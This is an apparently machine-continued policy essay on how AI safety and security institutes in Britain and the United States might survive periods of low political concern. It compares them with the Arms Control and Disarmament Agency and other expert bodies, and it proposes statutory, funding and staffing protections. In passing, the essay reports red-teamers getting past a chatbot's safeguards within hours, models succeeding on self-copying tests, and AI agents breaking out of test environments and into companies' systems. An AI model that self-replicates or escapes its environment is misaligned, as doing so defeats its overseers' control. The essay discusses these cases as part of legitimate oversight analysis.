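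It is unclear how many people left, as the Associated Press says only that the center "has experienced departures". At least one important specialist, Paul Christiano, stayed. He is a well-known researcher who had led work on alignment at OpenAI. *Gina Raimondo Unveils New US AI Safety Institute Leaders* (Cooper, 2024) listed him as head of AI safety, one of five people joining the institute's leadership in April 2024. Transformer still gave him that title in July 2026, after the institute had been renamed once and had changed directors several times. It also reported that many people considered the center's technical talent some of the strongest in Washington.

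Even an excellent staff of about 30 can be weakened by a few departures. The plan that CNA reported in October would move three senior officials from the center to the White House. A large department could easily absorb that loss, but these three could be a tenth of the center's staff and hold a much larger share of its experience. They would still work for the government, so their knowledge wouldn't be entirely lost, but they would have less time to run tests or train newcomers.

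### Competing with AI companies

Most American civil servants can't earn more than about $200,000 a year, because federal law ties their pay limit to the salaries of senior political appointees. Leading AI companies advertise research jobs at salaries well above that and add shares that may be worth more than the salary. Michael Kratsios had told Congress that this pay gap makes it hard to hire testers. He wanted the center to attract them for "tours of duty", a few years of public service before they return to their careers.

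The government can appoint specialists for fixed terms without the usual competition, and a 1970 law lets agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits for up to four years. The law doesn't cover employees of AI companies, who know the most advanced models best, so they have to resign to join the center. Collin Burns's departure after a few days as director is unlikely to have encouraged others to do so.

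Britain has tried harder to narrow the gap. The institute's job advertisements have offered its most senior researchers about £145,000 a year, roughly half of it as a special allowance for technical talent. A DSIT advertisement for one of the institute's research team leaders also offers an employer pension contribution of 28.97 percent and up to 30 days of paid leave. A good pension is worth most to someone who expects to stay for decades, so it may do little to attract a 25-year-old with a job offer in San Francisco.

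Some specialists join the institute despite the lower pay. Xander Davies was 25 when the New York Times described him leading its red team, the group that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. He had studied at Harvard and chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. The institute can offer early access to unreleased models from several competing companies, which no single company can. It has also recruited from the intelligence agencies and universities, where pay is closer to its own.

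The shortage seems to be real in both the UK and the US. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Wallich, a specialist, says that public bodies' AI safety staff and budgets aren't growing as fast as private AI research. He has an interest in saying so because he manages a fellowship that helps fill such jobs, but Kratsios, who has no such interest, described much the same problem. Wallich and a colleague from the British institute also developed training that has reached more than 400 civil servants. It gives the institute more colleagues who can understand its results, though it won't make them testers.

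### How quickly the knowledge goes out of date

Knowledge of a treaty stays useful for a long time. American diplomats finished negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992, and in 2013 the United States and Russia relied on it when they agreed to remove Syria's chemical weapons. Holum pointed out that this would have been much harder without the convention's existing procedures and experts. Someone who had worked on the text 20 years earlier still knew things a newcomer would have needed years to learn.

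Knowledge of how to test a particular AI model may last only months, partly because the testers make it obsolete. Davies's team got past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The team always reports such findings to the company, which then tries to fix the weakness. If the fix works, the team needs a new method next time. Tests also become less useful as models improve, because a test that nearly every model passes can no longer show which one is more dangerous. By 2025, models were already succeeding more than half the time on the British institute's self-copying tests.

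Other parts of the job change more slowly. Testers still have to design fair comparisons and judge whether a model failed because it lacked an ability or because the test was badly set up. Specialists in biology or computer security bring knowledge that took them years to acquire, and companies are more willing to share secrets with people they have dealt with before. Some of the practical know-how also exists as software. The British institute makes its testing platform, Inspect, publicly available, and DSIT describes the platform as an international reference point. New employees can start using Inspect on their first day, whereas ACDA's negotiating files were of little use without someone who knew what was in them.

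This difference changes how much harm staff turnover does. Holum complained that a diplomat on a three-year posting couldn't master a subject as intricate as arms control, and thought it easier to teach an expert to negotiate. AI changes a lot in three years, so Kratsios's tours of duty could suit a testing institute better than they would have suited ACDA. People from companies or universities bring current methods. But they may hope to return to a company whose models they have tested. And if everyone is on a short tour, nobody will remember why the institute stopped trusting a particular test.

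An AI institute would also recover from neglect differently. An arms control bureau that hired nobody for five years would still have had most of its knowledge, though its staff would have been five years closer to retirement. After a similar gap, an AI institute's remaining staff would know how to test models that hardly anyone still used. But with enough money the institute could recover faster, because AI companies would have kept training people in current skills, while nobody outside government was training replacements for ACDA's treaty lawyers on anything like that scale.

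In the spring of 2026, the British institute was the only government organization outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing. It published its findings six days after the company announced the model, which no government could have done if it had first needed to recruit and clear specialist staff.

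## How far the arms control comparison holds

ACDA's history is a warning to the AI institutes only if the two cases are alike in whatever makes a government body last. The argument behind the comparison runs roughly like this:

1. A small body of experts on a catastrophic risk depends on politicians who worry about that risk, because it has few other supporters.
2. The worry fades after some years without a disaster, even if the danger remains.
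3. ACDA lost its support, and then its separate existence, when worry about nuclear war faded.
4. The AI institutes resemble ACDA, so they may lose support in the same way.

People do stop worrying about dangers that haven't gone away. The historian Paul Boyer cited polls in which 64 percent of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16 percent did by the mid-1960s, when both superpowers had far more warheads. The rest of the argument, including its account of ACDA, is weaker.

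### Fear of nuclear war and ACDA's fortunes

For much of its life, ACDA was weak when public fear of nuclear war was high and strong when it was low, so the agency does not seem to have depended on that fear.

| Period | Fear of nuclear war | What happened to ACDA |
|---|---|---|
| 1961–63 | High, with crises over Berlin and Cuba | Congress created it |
| 1964–72 | Low | It did its best-known work, on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the first missile agreements |
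| 1973–78 | Low | Nixon cut it back, then Carter restored it |
| 1979–86 | High | It lost its leading role in the missile talks |
| 1987–99 | Falling, then low | Congress strengthened it in 1994 and abolished it four years later |

In June 1982 about a million people gathered in New York to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons. Seven months later Reagan removed ACDA's director, and the agency kept losing influence to the State Department.

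The president's attitude explains this record better than the public's. The Arms Control Association wrote that ACDA's effectiveness had always depended on the president's interest in arms control and on the agency's leadership. Johnson and Nixon wanted agreements with Moscow when few voters were demanding them. Reagan distrusted such agreements in his first term, even though many voters wanted them.

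Another cause, according to the Stimson Center, was that other parts of the government had acquired their own arms control experts. By 1992 ACDA had more expertise than they did in only a few areas, such as chemical disarmament and negotiations among many countries. It could also afford much less research than in the 1960s and 1970s.

Low concern mattered in the 1990s, though it didn't create ACDA's opponents. Jesse Helms disliked treaties and the State Department wanted the agency's work, and both would probably have taken the same positions if concern had been higher. But by then the agency lacked people outside government who would protest publicly on its behalf. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, five months before Clinton signed the law abolishing ACDA, and even the tests didn't prompt a campaign to save it. A lull in concern seems dangerous mainly because it leaves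 an institution without defenders when someone attacks it for other reasons.

### Negotiating treaties and testing models

ACDA negotiated treaties and argued for them, so opponents of arms control could object to its whole purpose. The AI institutes test models and advise. A politician who dislikes regulation may still want to know whether a model can break into a power company's network, so the institutes should be less of a target than ACDA was.

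But testing is also easier to stop. A treaty creates obligations to other governments, which notice when nobody attends a meeting or answers a question about an inspection. The State Department therefore had to continue most of ACDA's work after the agency closed in 1999. If an institute stops testing new models, companies can release them anyway, and no foreign government has a right to complain. An AI institute's functions are thus less likely than ACDA's to survive its closure.

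Ownership is another large difference. The American government made its own nuclear weapons, and ACDA's staff could learn about them from colleagues in other agencies. Companies own the most advanced AI models and can refuse to hand them over. But companies can also be useful allies. OpenAI has spoken up for the American center, and it's hard to imagine a missile manufacturer doing that for ACDA. Such support might continue after voters have lost interest.

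AI companies may prefer testers other than the government institutes. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have been promoting independent evaluation firms, but the Associated Press points out that the companies can limit these firms' access or stop using them. Private firms can do much of what an AI institute does, whereas none could have negotiated a treaty for the United States. A government that wanted to close an institute could therefore say that the market already provides the service.

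The timing also differs. ACDA lasted more than 37 years and closed more than seven years after the Soviet Union broke up, so its critics could plausibly say that part of its job was over. The British and American institutes changed their names and missions within 15 and 19 months of their founding, respectively. No event comparable to the Soviet collapse had reduced the danger from AI by 2025, even if concern about it had fallen, and the British institute's own tests showed models becoming more capable.

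### Whether 2025 was a lull

A lull is a period of low political concern, regardless of the level of risk. Almost all the evidence for a US lull in 2025 comes from the White House. Trump put two technology investors, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, in charge of AI policy. In January 2026, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, was still telling Congress that the administration would "push back against global AI governance" (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2026).

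The public was about as worried about AI as before. In Pew Research Center surveys, 52 percent of American adults were more concerned than excited about it in 2023, and 50 percent in 2025. Congress hadn't lost interest in AI either. Trump's budget request would have made the deepest cuts in federal science and technology spending since the Second World War, but according to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Congress largely rejected them. Congress's spending package gave NIST $1.85 billion, nearly half a billion more than Trump had requested. That included at least $55 million for measuring AI, and the package kept the center's own funding steady.

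In December 2025 Trump ordered his officials to challenge state laws on AI. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes objections from lawmakers in both parties and from Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis. This fight over who could regulate AI suggests that politicians still cared about it.

Much of this concern was about children, faked sexual images and jobs. The Pew question doesn't separate these from weapons or loss of control, so concern about the catastrophic risks that the institutes test for may have fallen while concern about AI in general stayed high. But the simpler explanation for what happened to the American institute is a change of government. The new president had promised to undo his predecessor's AI policy and began on his first day.

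This explanation doesn't work for Britain, where the same Labour government promised in November 2024 to establish the institute in law and renamed it the following February. Governments' attitudes to AI safety had changed in between. Three days before the renaming, at an AI summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety, and Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. Ministers may have been losing interest in safety, or they may have wanted to stay aligned with the United States.

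Britain therefore came closer to a real lull in interest, yet its institute lost less. It kept publishing and took only a modest budget cut, while the American center soon began losing directors and its freedom to publish. Neither body has yet been through several years in which voters, legislators, companies and ministers all lost interest at once, which is the situation the comparison with ACDA is meant to warn about.

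### The alarm of 2026

Concern about AI rose steeply in 2026. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) called that month's orders and export controls "an unprecedented expansion of federal oversight over frontier AI". If small expert bodies rise and fall with concern about their subject, the American center should have done well.

The US institute gained testing agreements with three more companies, and backing in Congress and the White House for a founding statute and a larger budget. By early December, only the agreements had taken effect, and Trump had given other agencies the lead in measuring how well new models could hack.

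On 29 September Trump and the leaders of several technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. According to the text in RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), each company promised to:

- monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking,
- have an internal team check that the monitoring works,
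- hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and
- put a committee of its board in charge of overseeing all this.

The four promises don't mention the government's own testers. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group that works on technology, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if companies have their own evaluators and hire others. The administration hadn't said how it would check that companies kept their promises, although the center would be an obvious choice.

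More help may come from the new Congress. In an NBC exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates in November. But the question combined AI with data centers, and a voter angry about a data center's effect on electricity bills may have no opinion on model testing. So far, the alarm of 2026 has raised the subject's profile more than it has helped the center, as happened with ACDA in the early 1980s.

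### Four other bodies

ACDA is only one case, and people usually cite it because it closed. If we study only closed agencies, their features will seem to lead to closure, even those they share with agencies that are still running. Comparing ACDA with four other expert bodies is a better test. Two of the four have closed and two are still open, and they differ in whether they had a statute and how close they were to a department. They aren't a random sample, and none of them works on quite the same kind of danger.

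Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) by statute in 1972 to advise it on science and technology, under a board of members from both parties. The New Republic's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* cites a 1990 survey in which half of congressional staff called the office very useful and nobody called it useless. Republicans still promised to eliminate it after winning Congress in 1994. Their Senate policy committee, quoted in *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, thought another congressional office could "probably" take over many of its duties. Congress ended OTA's funding but did not repeal the 1972 act, and the office closed on 29 September 1995, according to its own *The OTA Legacy*. A bipartisan bill of 29 October 2026 would revive it by amending that act, as MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office*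 reports. Similar bills since 2019 have failed. The new bill specifies no funding, according to FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*, and the latest funding request was for $6 million.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. It began in 1967 inside the Transportation Department, whose aviation agency it often had to criticize. In 1972 the board recommended changes to the cargo door of the DC-10 airliner, but the aviation agency settled for an informal arrangement with the manufacturer. In March 1974 a door failed on a DC-10 near Paris and 346 people died. Congress passed an act at the end of that year making the board independent of the department. Its five members serve fixed terms, and no more than three may come from one party. The board can't enforce its recommendations,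 but by its own count more than 80 percent have led to changes. It still criticizes the government publicly. In December 2025 its chair, Jennifer Homendy, attacked part of a defense bill on military flights near Washington's main airport, though Congress passed the bill anyway. That May, Trump had dismissed the board's vice chair, who had not finished his term, so a fixed term may no longer protect a member.

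The British government set up the Sustainable Development Commission in 2000, without an act of Parliament, to advise ministers on combining economic growth with care for the environment. It later began checking how well departments were doing. In 2006 it advised against the new nuclear power stations that Tony Blair favored. In May 2010 a new prime minister, David Cameron, promised the "greenest government ever", but two months later his ministers withdrew the commission's funding. They said departments would take responsibility for sustainable development themselves. This left no outside body with the job of checking them all.

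The Climate Change Act 2008 created the Climate Change Committee and requires it to report to Parliament every year on progress in cutting emissions. The act also makes the government set a legal limit on emissions, called a carbon budget, for each five-year period. Business News Wales' *Fairness Must Drive Seventh Carbon Budget Plans, MPs Tell Government* gives 30 June 2026 as the deadline for the latest budget. Four weeks before that, the government proposed cutting emissions by about 87 percent for 2038 to 2042, a level the committee endorsed, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Energy security, jobs and investment boost through climate action*. Holder's *'A decisive moment'* reports that MPs approved the budget over Conservative and Reform UK opposition. The committee also still argues with ministers in public. In November its chair warned the transport secretary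 that weakening targets for electric car sales would probably put Britain's legal climate targets out of reach, according to Primary Ignition's *CCC tells Transport Secretary that weakening the ZEV mandate would likely breach* (2026).

The Climate Change Committee's future depends on the next election. In October 2025 the Conservatives promised to repeal its founding act if they won a majority, according to Ward (2025) in *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*. In September 2026 a Conservative MP, Andrew Bowie, planned to propose abolishing the committee as well, but his party dropped the plan the night before. Heylings suggests in *The Conservatives have traded conservation for a scorched earth policy* that this was because Bowie had just joined the opposition's front bench, and the procedure he was using is meant for backbenchers.

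### How ACDA's lessons fare in the other cases

| Lesson from ACDA | Cases that support it | Cases that count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A statute slows closure | Climate Change Committee, Sustainable Development Commission | OTA |
| A change in who governs is more dangerous than fading concern | OTA, Sustainable Development Commission | NTSB, which has outlasted many changes of president |
| Separation from a department protects an independent voice | NTSB, Climate Change Committee | Sustainable Development Commission, which was outspoken but easy to close |
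| Most of the work continues after the body closes | OTA, in part and after a long gap | Sustainable Development Commission |

The two British bodies come closest to a controlled comparison of how well a statute protects against closure. Both worked on the environment, and the same ministers reviewed both in 2010. The ministers closed the commission, which had no statute, and kept the committee, which had one. The committee had other advantages, since it was new and nearly every MP had voted for the act that created it. Even so, closing the commission needed only a funding decision, while abolishing the committee would have needed a new law.

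OTA closed because Congress withheld its annual funding, even though its founding act remained in force. ACDA also depended on annual appropriations, so its statute may have looked stronger than it was because nobody managed to cut off the money completely.

What the law makes other people do also matters. A British government that ignored the Climate Change Committee would still have to set a carbon budget by a fixed date, and MPs would have to vote on it. Nobody had to respond to an OTA report, and the same was true of most of ACDA's reports, although Congress had to receive them. Yet a legal duty to decide doesn't guarantee good decisions or action afterwards. In November 2026 the Commons ESNZ Committee, which oversees energy and climate policy, criticized the government for failing to act on the Climate Change Committee's advice about preparing for a hotter climate.

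Fading concern alone does not explain any of the closures. The 1994 election brought to power the people who closed OTA and sought to close ACDA. The Sustainable Development Commission lost its funding while a new prime minister was promoting his environmental ambitions. The threat to the Climate Change Committee has grown even as the weather has become more alarming, because the parties no longer agree about what to do. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told a UN summit in November that the old consensus on climate "has broken down", according to London Business News' *‘A bunch of waffling delegates’*. If this pattern applies to AI, becoming identified with one party is at least as great a danger to the institutes as being forgotten. So far, the American bills to codify the center have had sponsors from both parties.

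The NTSB has an advantage over ACDA because accidents keep happening. Each crash reminds people why the board exists, and investigators can usually find out what went wrong. ACDA worked to prevent a war that never came, so its successes were invisible and its critics could call it unnecessary. AI testing was closer to ACDA's position until 2026, when AI agents began breaking into real companies' systems. If such incidents continue, the institutes may never face a lull as long as the one after the Cuban missile crisis.

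The ACDA comparison is probably most misleading about what happens after an agency closes. ACDA's staff moved together to a department that had to continue their work, but no other body had to continue the work of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Congress did not have its audit office, the GAO, try similar studies until 2002, and the GAO had produced only 16 by 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (Sargent 2020). The GAO then set up a larger team and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140. This substitute has made OTA harder to revive. According to the same report, an outside review of Congress's needs did not consider reviving OTA because Congress had already spent years building up the GAO.

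Like the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), an AI institute produces advice, and no treaty obliges anyone to keep producing it. OTA's published reports remained useful after it closed in 1995. During the anthrax attacks of 2001, members of Congress turned to its 1993 report on weapons of mass destruction, which estimated how many people an anthrax release over Washington could kill. Reports on particular AI models go out of date much faster, and Congress can't consult those that the American center never published.

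## Design choices for a period of low concern

Legislators tend to write AI laws soon after something has frightened them, but those laws govern an institute for years. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, described the pattern to Transformer as "punctuated equilibria", in which little happens for a long time and then Congress acts in a short burst. Supporters of an AI institute may get only one or two chances to shape its design before the next lull. They probably won't get everything they ask for, so they need to know which protections work.

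### Duties to test, publish and report

Writing an institute's tasks into a statute protects them from a secretary who would rather drop them. Promises without a statute behind them don't last as well. Graham recalled that ACDA's officials pressed for a formal presidential directive because they wanted the terms of their merger to bind later presidents. The White House asked why Clinton's public announcement wasn't enough. Clinton's administration finally issued the directive in June 1998, which guaranteed the new under secretary an invitation to every National Security Council meeting on arms control. By 2005, according to Graham, the Bush administration had no interest in giving the under secretary a separate seat.

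The main drawback of naming an institute's duties in law is that they go out of date. A list written in 2023 would probably have had a lot about labeling AI-generated images and little about agents that break out of their test environments. Duties should last longer if the law specifies what the institute must produce and how often, and leaves the methods to its staff. For example, the law could require the institute to test every year whether the most capable models can help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to test for any other danger the director considers serious. That requirement would have made sense in 2023 and still would today.

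A duty to publish addresses a different threat, which CAISI faced in June 2026 when officials told it to stop releasing reports. Finlay (2026) argues in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* that rigorous science isn't enough unless others can debate and revise it. She heads the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies.

Publication also has drawbacks. A report may help an attacker, and a company that volunteers its models may stop if every failure becomes public. One compromise would be to publish each report automatically after, say, 90 days, but let the director withhold a passage by telling a congressional committee in writing what it contains and why it should be withheld. Officials could still hide a finding, but they would have to leave a record of doing so. The law should also require each report to name the models tested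 and give their scores, because ACDA's first arms control impact statements showed how little an unwilling agency can write.

Reporting duties probably offer the most protection for the resources they require, which are small. ACDA's reporting continued under several unsympathetic directors. Reporting duties also seem more likely to survive a court challenge than limits on firing a director, which a June 2026 Supreme Court decision mostly eliminated.

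### A fixed term for the director

A five-year or six-year term can keep a director in office through a change of president. It is meant to stop an incoming administration from replacing the head of an expert body simply because someone else made the appointment, though it also keeps a bad director in office. A fixed term protects a director only if the president can't end it early, and Congress can no longer guarantee that for most agencies.

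In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed him to do so only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. On 29 June 2026, six of the nine US Supreme Court justices held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this restriction was unconstitutional. They reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must therefore be free to dismiss the officials who use it. They overruled what was left of a 1935 decision that had protected the same commission.

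Congress can still set the length of a term. In a passage about James Madison, the majority accepted the idea of a limited term "subject to Presidential removal in the interim". The FBI director already serves on that basis. The term is ten years, but Trump fired James Comey in 2017, less than four years into his. The modest benefit of such a term is that the post doesn't fall vacant at each election, so a new president who wants a different director has to fire the old one in public.

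A body that only tests and reports might still qualify for stronger protection. The Court left open the position of offices that exercise no executive power, and it recalled an earlier ruling about powers "of an investigative and informative nature". An institute that tests models by agreement and publishes the results does not write binding rules, decide cases or sue companies, as the FTC does. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) quotes the majority as explaining that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress "against private parties", which does not seem to describe voluntary testing.

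But this argument is unreliable. The dissenting justices listed agencies whose protections are now in doubt, and National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026) notes that the list includes the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents and can't punish anyone. The argument would also weaken if Congress let the institute license auditors or delay a release, because the institute would then look much more like the FTC. Congress may have to choose between protecting the director from removal and giving the director authority over companies.

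| Official | Protection from dismissal in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Member of a commission that regulates companies | Probably none |
| Head of a body that only tests and reports | Undecided |
| Director appointed by a department secretary | Undecided; older rulings allow some limits |
| Governor of the Federal Reserve, the central bank | Protected for now |
| Head of an office in the Library of Congress | In dispute |

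The third row matters most for the American center. Under H.R. 9363 the commerce secretary would appoint its director, which would probably make the director an inferior officer, meaning one who works under a more senior official. The Congressional Research Service points out that two older decisions let Congress limit the removal of some inferior officers, and that the Court didn't say whether those decisions still hold. A director inside a department may therefore now have a better legal claim to protection from removal than the head of a separate agency.

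The Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal is unlikely to help an AI institute. The Congressional Research Service says the Court upheld that protection in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes a narrower ruling, in which the Court faulted the administration for not letting Lisa Cook argue her case. On either reading, the bank's special treatment depends on a history going back to the country's first national banks, and no AI institute has a similar history.

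Congress could instead place an institute in the legislative branch, as it did with the Office of Technology Assessment, but whether that would protect the institute's head from removal by the president is also unsettled. Roll Call's *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job* (2026) reported on 30 June that the Court had let Shira Perlmutter, who runs the Library's Copyright Office, remain in her post. On 1 October the administration was still asking an appeals court to let it remove her (Lidgett, 2026, *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*).

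The Court has since shown no sign of changing its position. On 19 October it refused to hear the case of Gwynne Wilcox, whom Trump had dismissed from the National Labor Relations Board. The refusal leaves in place an appeals court's ruling that Congress can't restrict the president's power to remove the board's members, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Won’t Hear Challenge to NLRB Member Removal* (2026).

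Adding a protection clause anyway would carry little legal risk, because the Court usually strikes out the faulty clause and leaves the rest of the act standing. The political risk is that Congress might give an agency powers it would trust only to an independent director, then find that it has given them to the president.

The Congressional Research Service suggests other methods, such as requiring the Senate's consent to an appointment or a minimum number of board members before an agency can act. These methods work by stopping the agency from acting, which suits legislators who fear an overactive regulator. They would be a poor choice for a testing institute, because its opponents would welcome a stoppage. Helms refused to fill posts at ACDA, and the institute's opponents could do the same. It would be more useful for the law to name a senior career scientist to take over automatically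 when the director leaves, so that opponents can't weaken the institute by leaving the post vacant.

### Money for several years

An annual appropriation lapses unless Congress renews it, so opponents can close an institute by doing nothing. An institute funded for several years at a time can sign longer contracts for computing and offer specialists jobs that don't depend on the next budget. But legislators then lose an annual chance to question its spending, which may be why they grant such funding sparingly.

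Advance funding also offers limited protection, since a later Congress can take the money back. Congress used to fund the Corporation for Public Broadcasting two years ahead to protect it from political pressure. In July 2025, Congress canceled about $1.1 billion that it had already approved for the next two years, and the corporation soon began to shut down.

The committee that writes an institute's statute does not necessarily control its money. According to Transformer, a House rule kept H.R. 9363 from authorizing more than the $20 million ceiling that the Appropriations Committee imposed. Representative Obernolte gave a different explanation in public, saying that nobody yet knew how much the center needed.

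An institute that can't get several years of full funding could ask for guaranteed funding for its core staff. Thirty specialists at $250,000 each, including benefits, would cost $7.5 million a year. Congress could commit that sum for five years and decide on computing and outside research annually, since after a budget cut it is harder to rebuild a team than to buy computing again.

### Several users in government

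If several departments rely on an institute's work, each has a reason to object when someone tries to close it. ACDA had this kind of support in 1993, when the State Department first tried to absorb it. Graham says that the Defense Secretary's office and the Energy Department wanted ACDA to stay independent and grow stronger. The White House, the CIA and the Joint Chiefs' office were friendly but neutral, and only the State Department opposed ACDA's independence.

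By December 1996 that support had gone. According to Graham, ACDA had no backing in the executive branch and attracted little interest from groups outside it. The other departments had probably approved of ACDA without depending on it, so losing it did them little harm.

An AI institute needs users who would notice its absence within weeks. A rule requiring agencies to get its test results before buying a model for sensitive work would create such users, including veterans' hospitals and the tax service. The Super Intelligence Force might supply others. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that the force will coordinate the government's dealings with consumer groups and the operators of critical infrastructure, who need to know what AI agents can do to their systems.

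A center with about 30 staff could spend all its time on routine requests to check products for other agencies and none looking for abilities that nobody has thought to ask about. To prevent this, a director could reserve perhaps a third of staff time for the center's own research, and the law could protect that share. The center should also serve some users outside the security agencies, which might otherwise decide to do the testing themselves.

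### Careers for specialists

A technical career track lets specialists rise in rank and pay without becoming general managers. This is a remedy for the slow loss of expertise that followed ACDA's merger, when diplomats took more of the senior posts. It costs money and makes a small body look top-heavy. Holum says the merger plan deliberately gave small bureaus many senior officials because the bureaus' main work was policy and negotiation. The State Department's managers, who were used to large bureaus with many ranks below the top, eventually cut the senior posts.

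A law could set a minimum number of senior technical posts, but it shouldn't try to keep everyone for life, because skills in AI testing go out of date too quickly. A sensible mix might be one-third permanent staff and two-thirds on terms of two to four years. *Slaughter* has made even the permanent jobs a little less secure, because its reasoning may extend to the laws that protect ordinary civil servants, according to the Congressional Research Service.

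Scott Kupor, the personnel chief who helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, could be an ally for the center. He can't raise the legal limit on federal pay, but his office strongly influences how quickly agencies hire.

### Archives and shared test tools

Good records let a new team start where the old one stopped. For an AI institute, these would include the test software, the raw results and a short note on what went wrong with each test. The notes are most likely to be missing, because nobody needs them while the person who ran the test still works there. Keeping records takes time away from testing, and a stolen archive could help an attacker.

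Unlike treaty records, test questions become less useful when published, because developers can train on them. But questions held only by the institute may be lost if it closes. It makes sense to publish the testing software and store a confidential copy of the questions with a second organization.

MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a NIST service announced in July 2026 that scores AI models on data their developers never see. Outside experts can contribute data. The program is run by a NIST division separate from the center, so it might continue if the center closed. It initially covers only quantum science, genomics and public safety, but NIST could use the same arrangement to test models on hacking or dangerous chemistry.

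Archives are cheap, and nobody has much reason to oppose them, but they preserve only what people write down. A new team would still have to win the trust of the companies whose models it wants to test and learn which old tests are worth running.

### Capacity outside government

Universities, nonprofits and private testing firms can keep specialists employed when a government loses interest. They can also complain publicly when someone threatens the government's own institute, which hardly anyone did for ACDA.

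The consortium around the American center shows that a government can revive outside work after a gap. NIST says it restarted a team on chemical and biological security when it relaunched the group in 2026 as the NIST AI Consortium. This was possible partly because such specialists work for universities and companies as well as the government. But FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* found that NIST had shared no records of the consortium's meetings or achievements, so outsiders can't tell what the earlier team learned. An outside group that the government convenes will also tend to follow the government's priorities. Existing members of the consortium had to sign an amendment accepting its new scope.

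The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal body that would be more independent of the companies. The clearinghouse would set minimum standards for private auditors and accredit those that meet them, but it wouldn't test models itself. AI companies that opted in would pay fees to support the system, and the clearinghouse would assign auditors to them.

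Assigning the auditors is the best part of the proposal. An auditor whom a company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, because the company can hire someone else next year. If the clearinghouse chooses, an auditor has less to gain from pleasing a particular client. The fees could also support several competing teams, so the loss of any one would matter less.

Garcia and Siegel Singh cite *Slaughter* as one reason to rely on private auditors. They also cite *Loper Bright*, a 2024 decision that told courts to stop deferring to agencies when a law is unclear. They expect federal agencies to become less able to provide neutral technical oversight themselves. But the clearinghouse would also be federal, and the president could probably replace whoever ran it. A hostile administration could then accredit lenient auditors.

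The voluntary fee is a bigger weakness, because companies have the least reason to join when customers and politicians aren't worried, which is when the auditors would need the money. Congress could make the fee compulsory or require agencies to buy only audited models. Either would make the income steadier, but a compulsory fee would meet more resistance and strengthen the case that the clearinghouse exercises executive power.

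### The international network

Other governments can provide spare capacity too. On 21 November 2024, testing bodies from ten members met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding statement (2024) lists Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The launch followed a declaration on cooperation in AI safety science made at a summit in Seoul that May.

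The network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science a year later. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) dates the announcement to 8 December 2025, and the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says members had confirmed the change in San Diego the week before. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) lists the same ten members, including the United States, and reports that Britain became the coordinator.

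The members have since met in Seoul and issued a shared document on good practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. Partners can preserve skill in evaluation better than other kinds of skill. If the American center stopped work for three years, its successor could read how the others design a fair test, use Britain's published software and send new staff to London or Singapore for training.

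Access is harder to replace. Most of the leading developers are American, and they let foreign institutes test unreleased models voluntarily. The US government can also interfere, since an order like the June 2026 ban on foreign users of two Anthropic models could shut out British testers as well. Foreign institutes could still test Chinese models with published weights, so their skills wouldn't disappear, but they could fall behind on the most advanced systems.

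A foreign institute can't take over the American center's role inside the US government. It won't have the same access to American intelligence, and British officials won't sit in White House meetings to explain test results. Partners can keep the knowledge available, but US officials would have to seek it out.

The network gives good protection if governments lose interest at different times. That's a risky assumption, since political moods spread between countries, as Britain's turn away from the word "safety" in early 2025 suggested. A network that depends on one well-funded member is also vulnerable to a policy change in that member's country.

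Finlay wants to strengthen the network and connect it to the UN's Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 researchers. All 193 UN member states established the panel, so it has a broader base than the network, which has ten members. But the Trump administration has said it will resist global AI governance, and closer ties to the UN might give the US a reason to leave the network.

### Three designs and three shocks

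Comparing three versions of a hypothetical AI institute shows how the choices work together. Each version has 100 staff and $60 million a year, and tests models that companies volunteer.

- The executive unit belongs to a department, which created it by its own decision.
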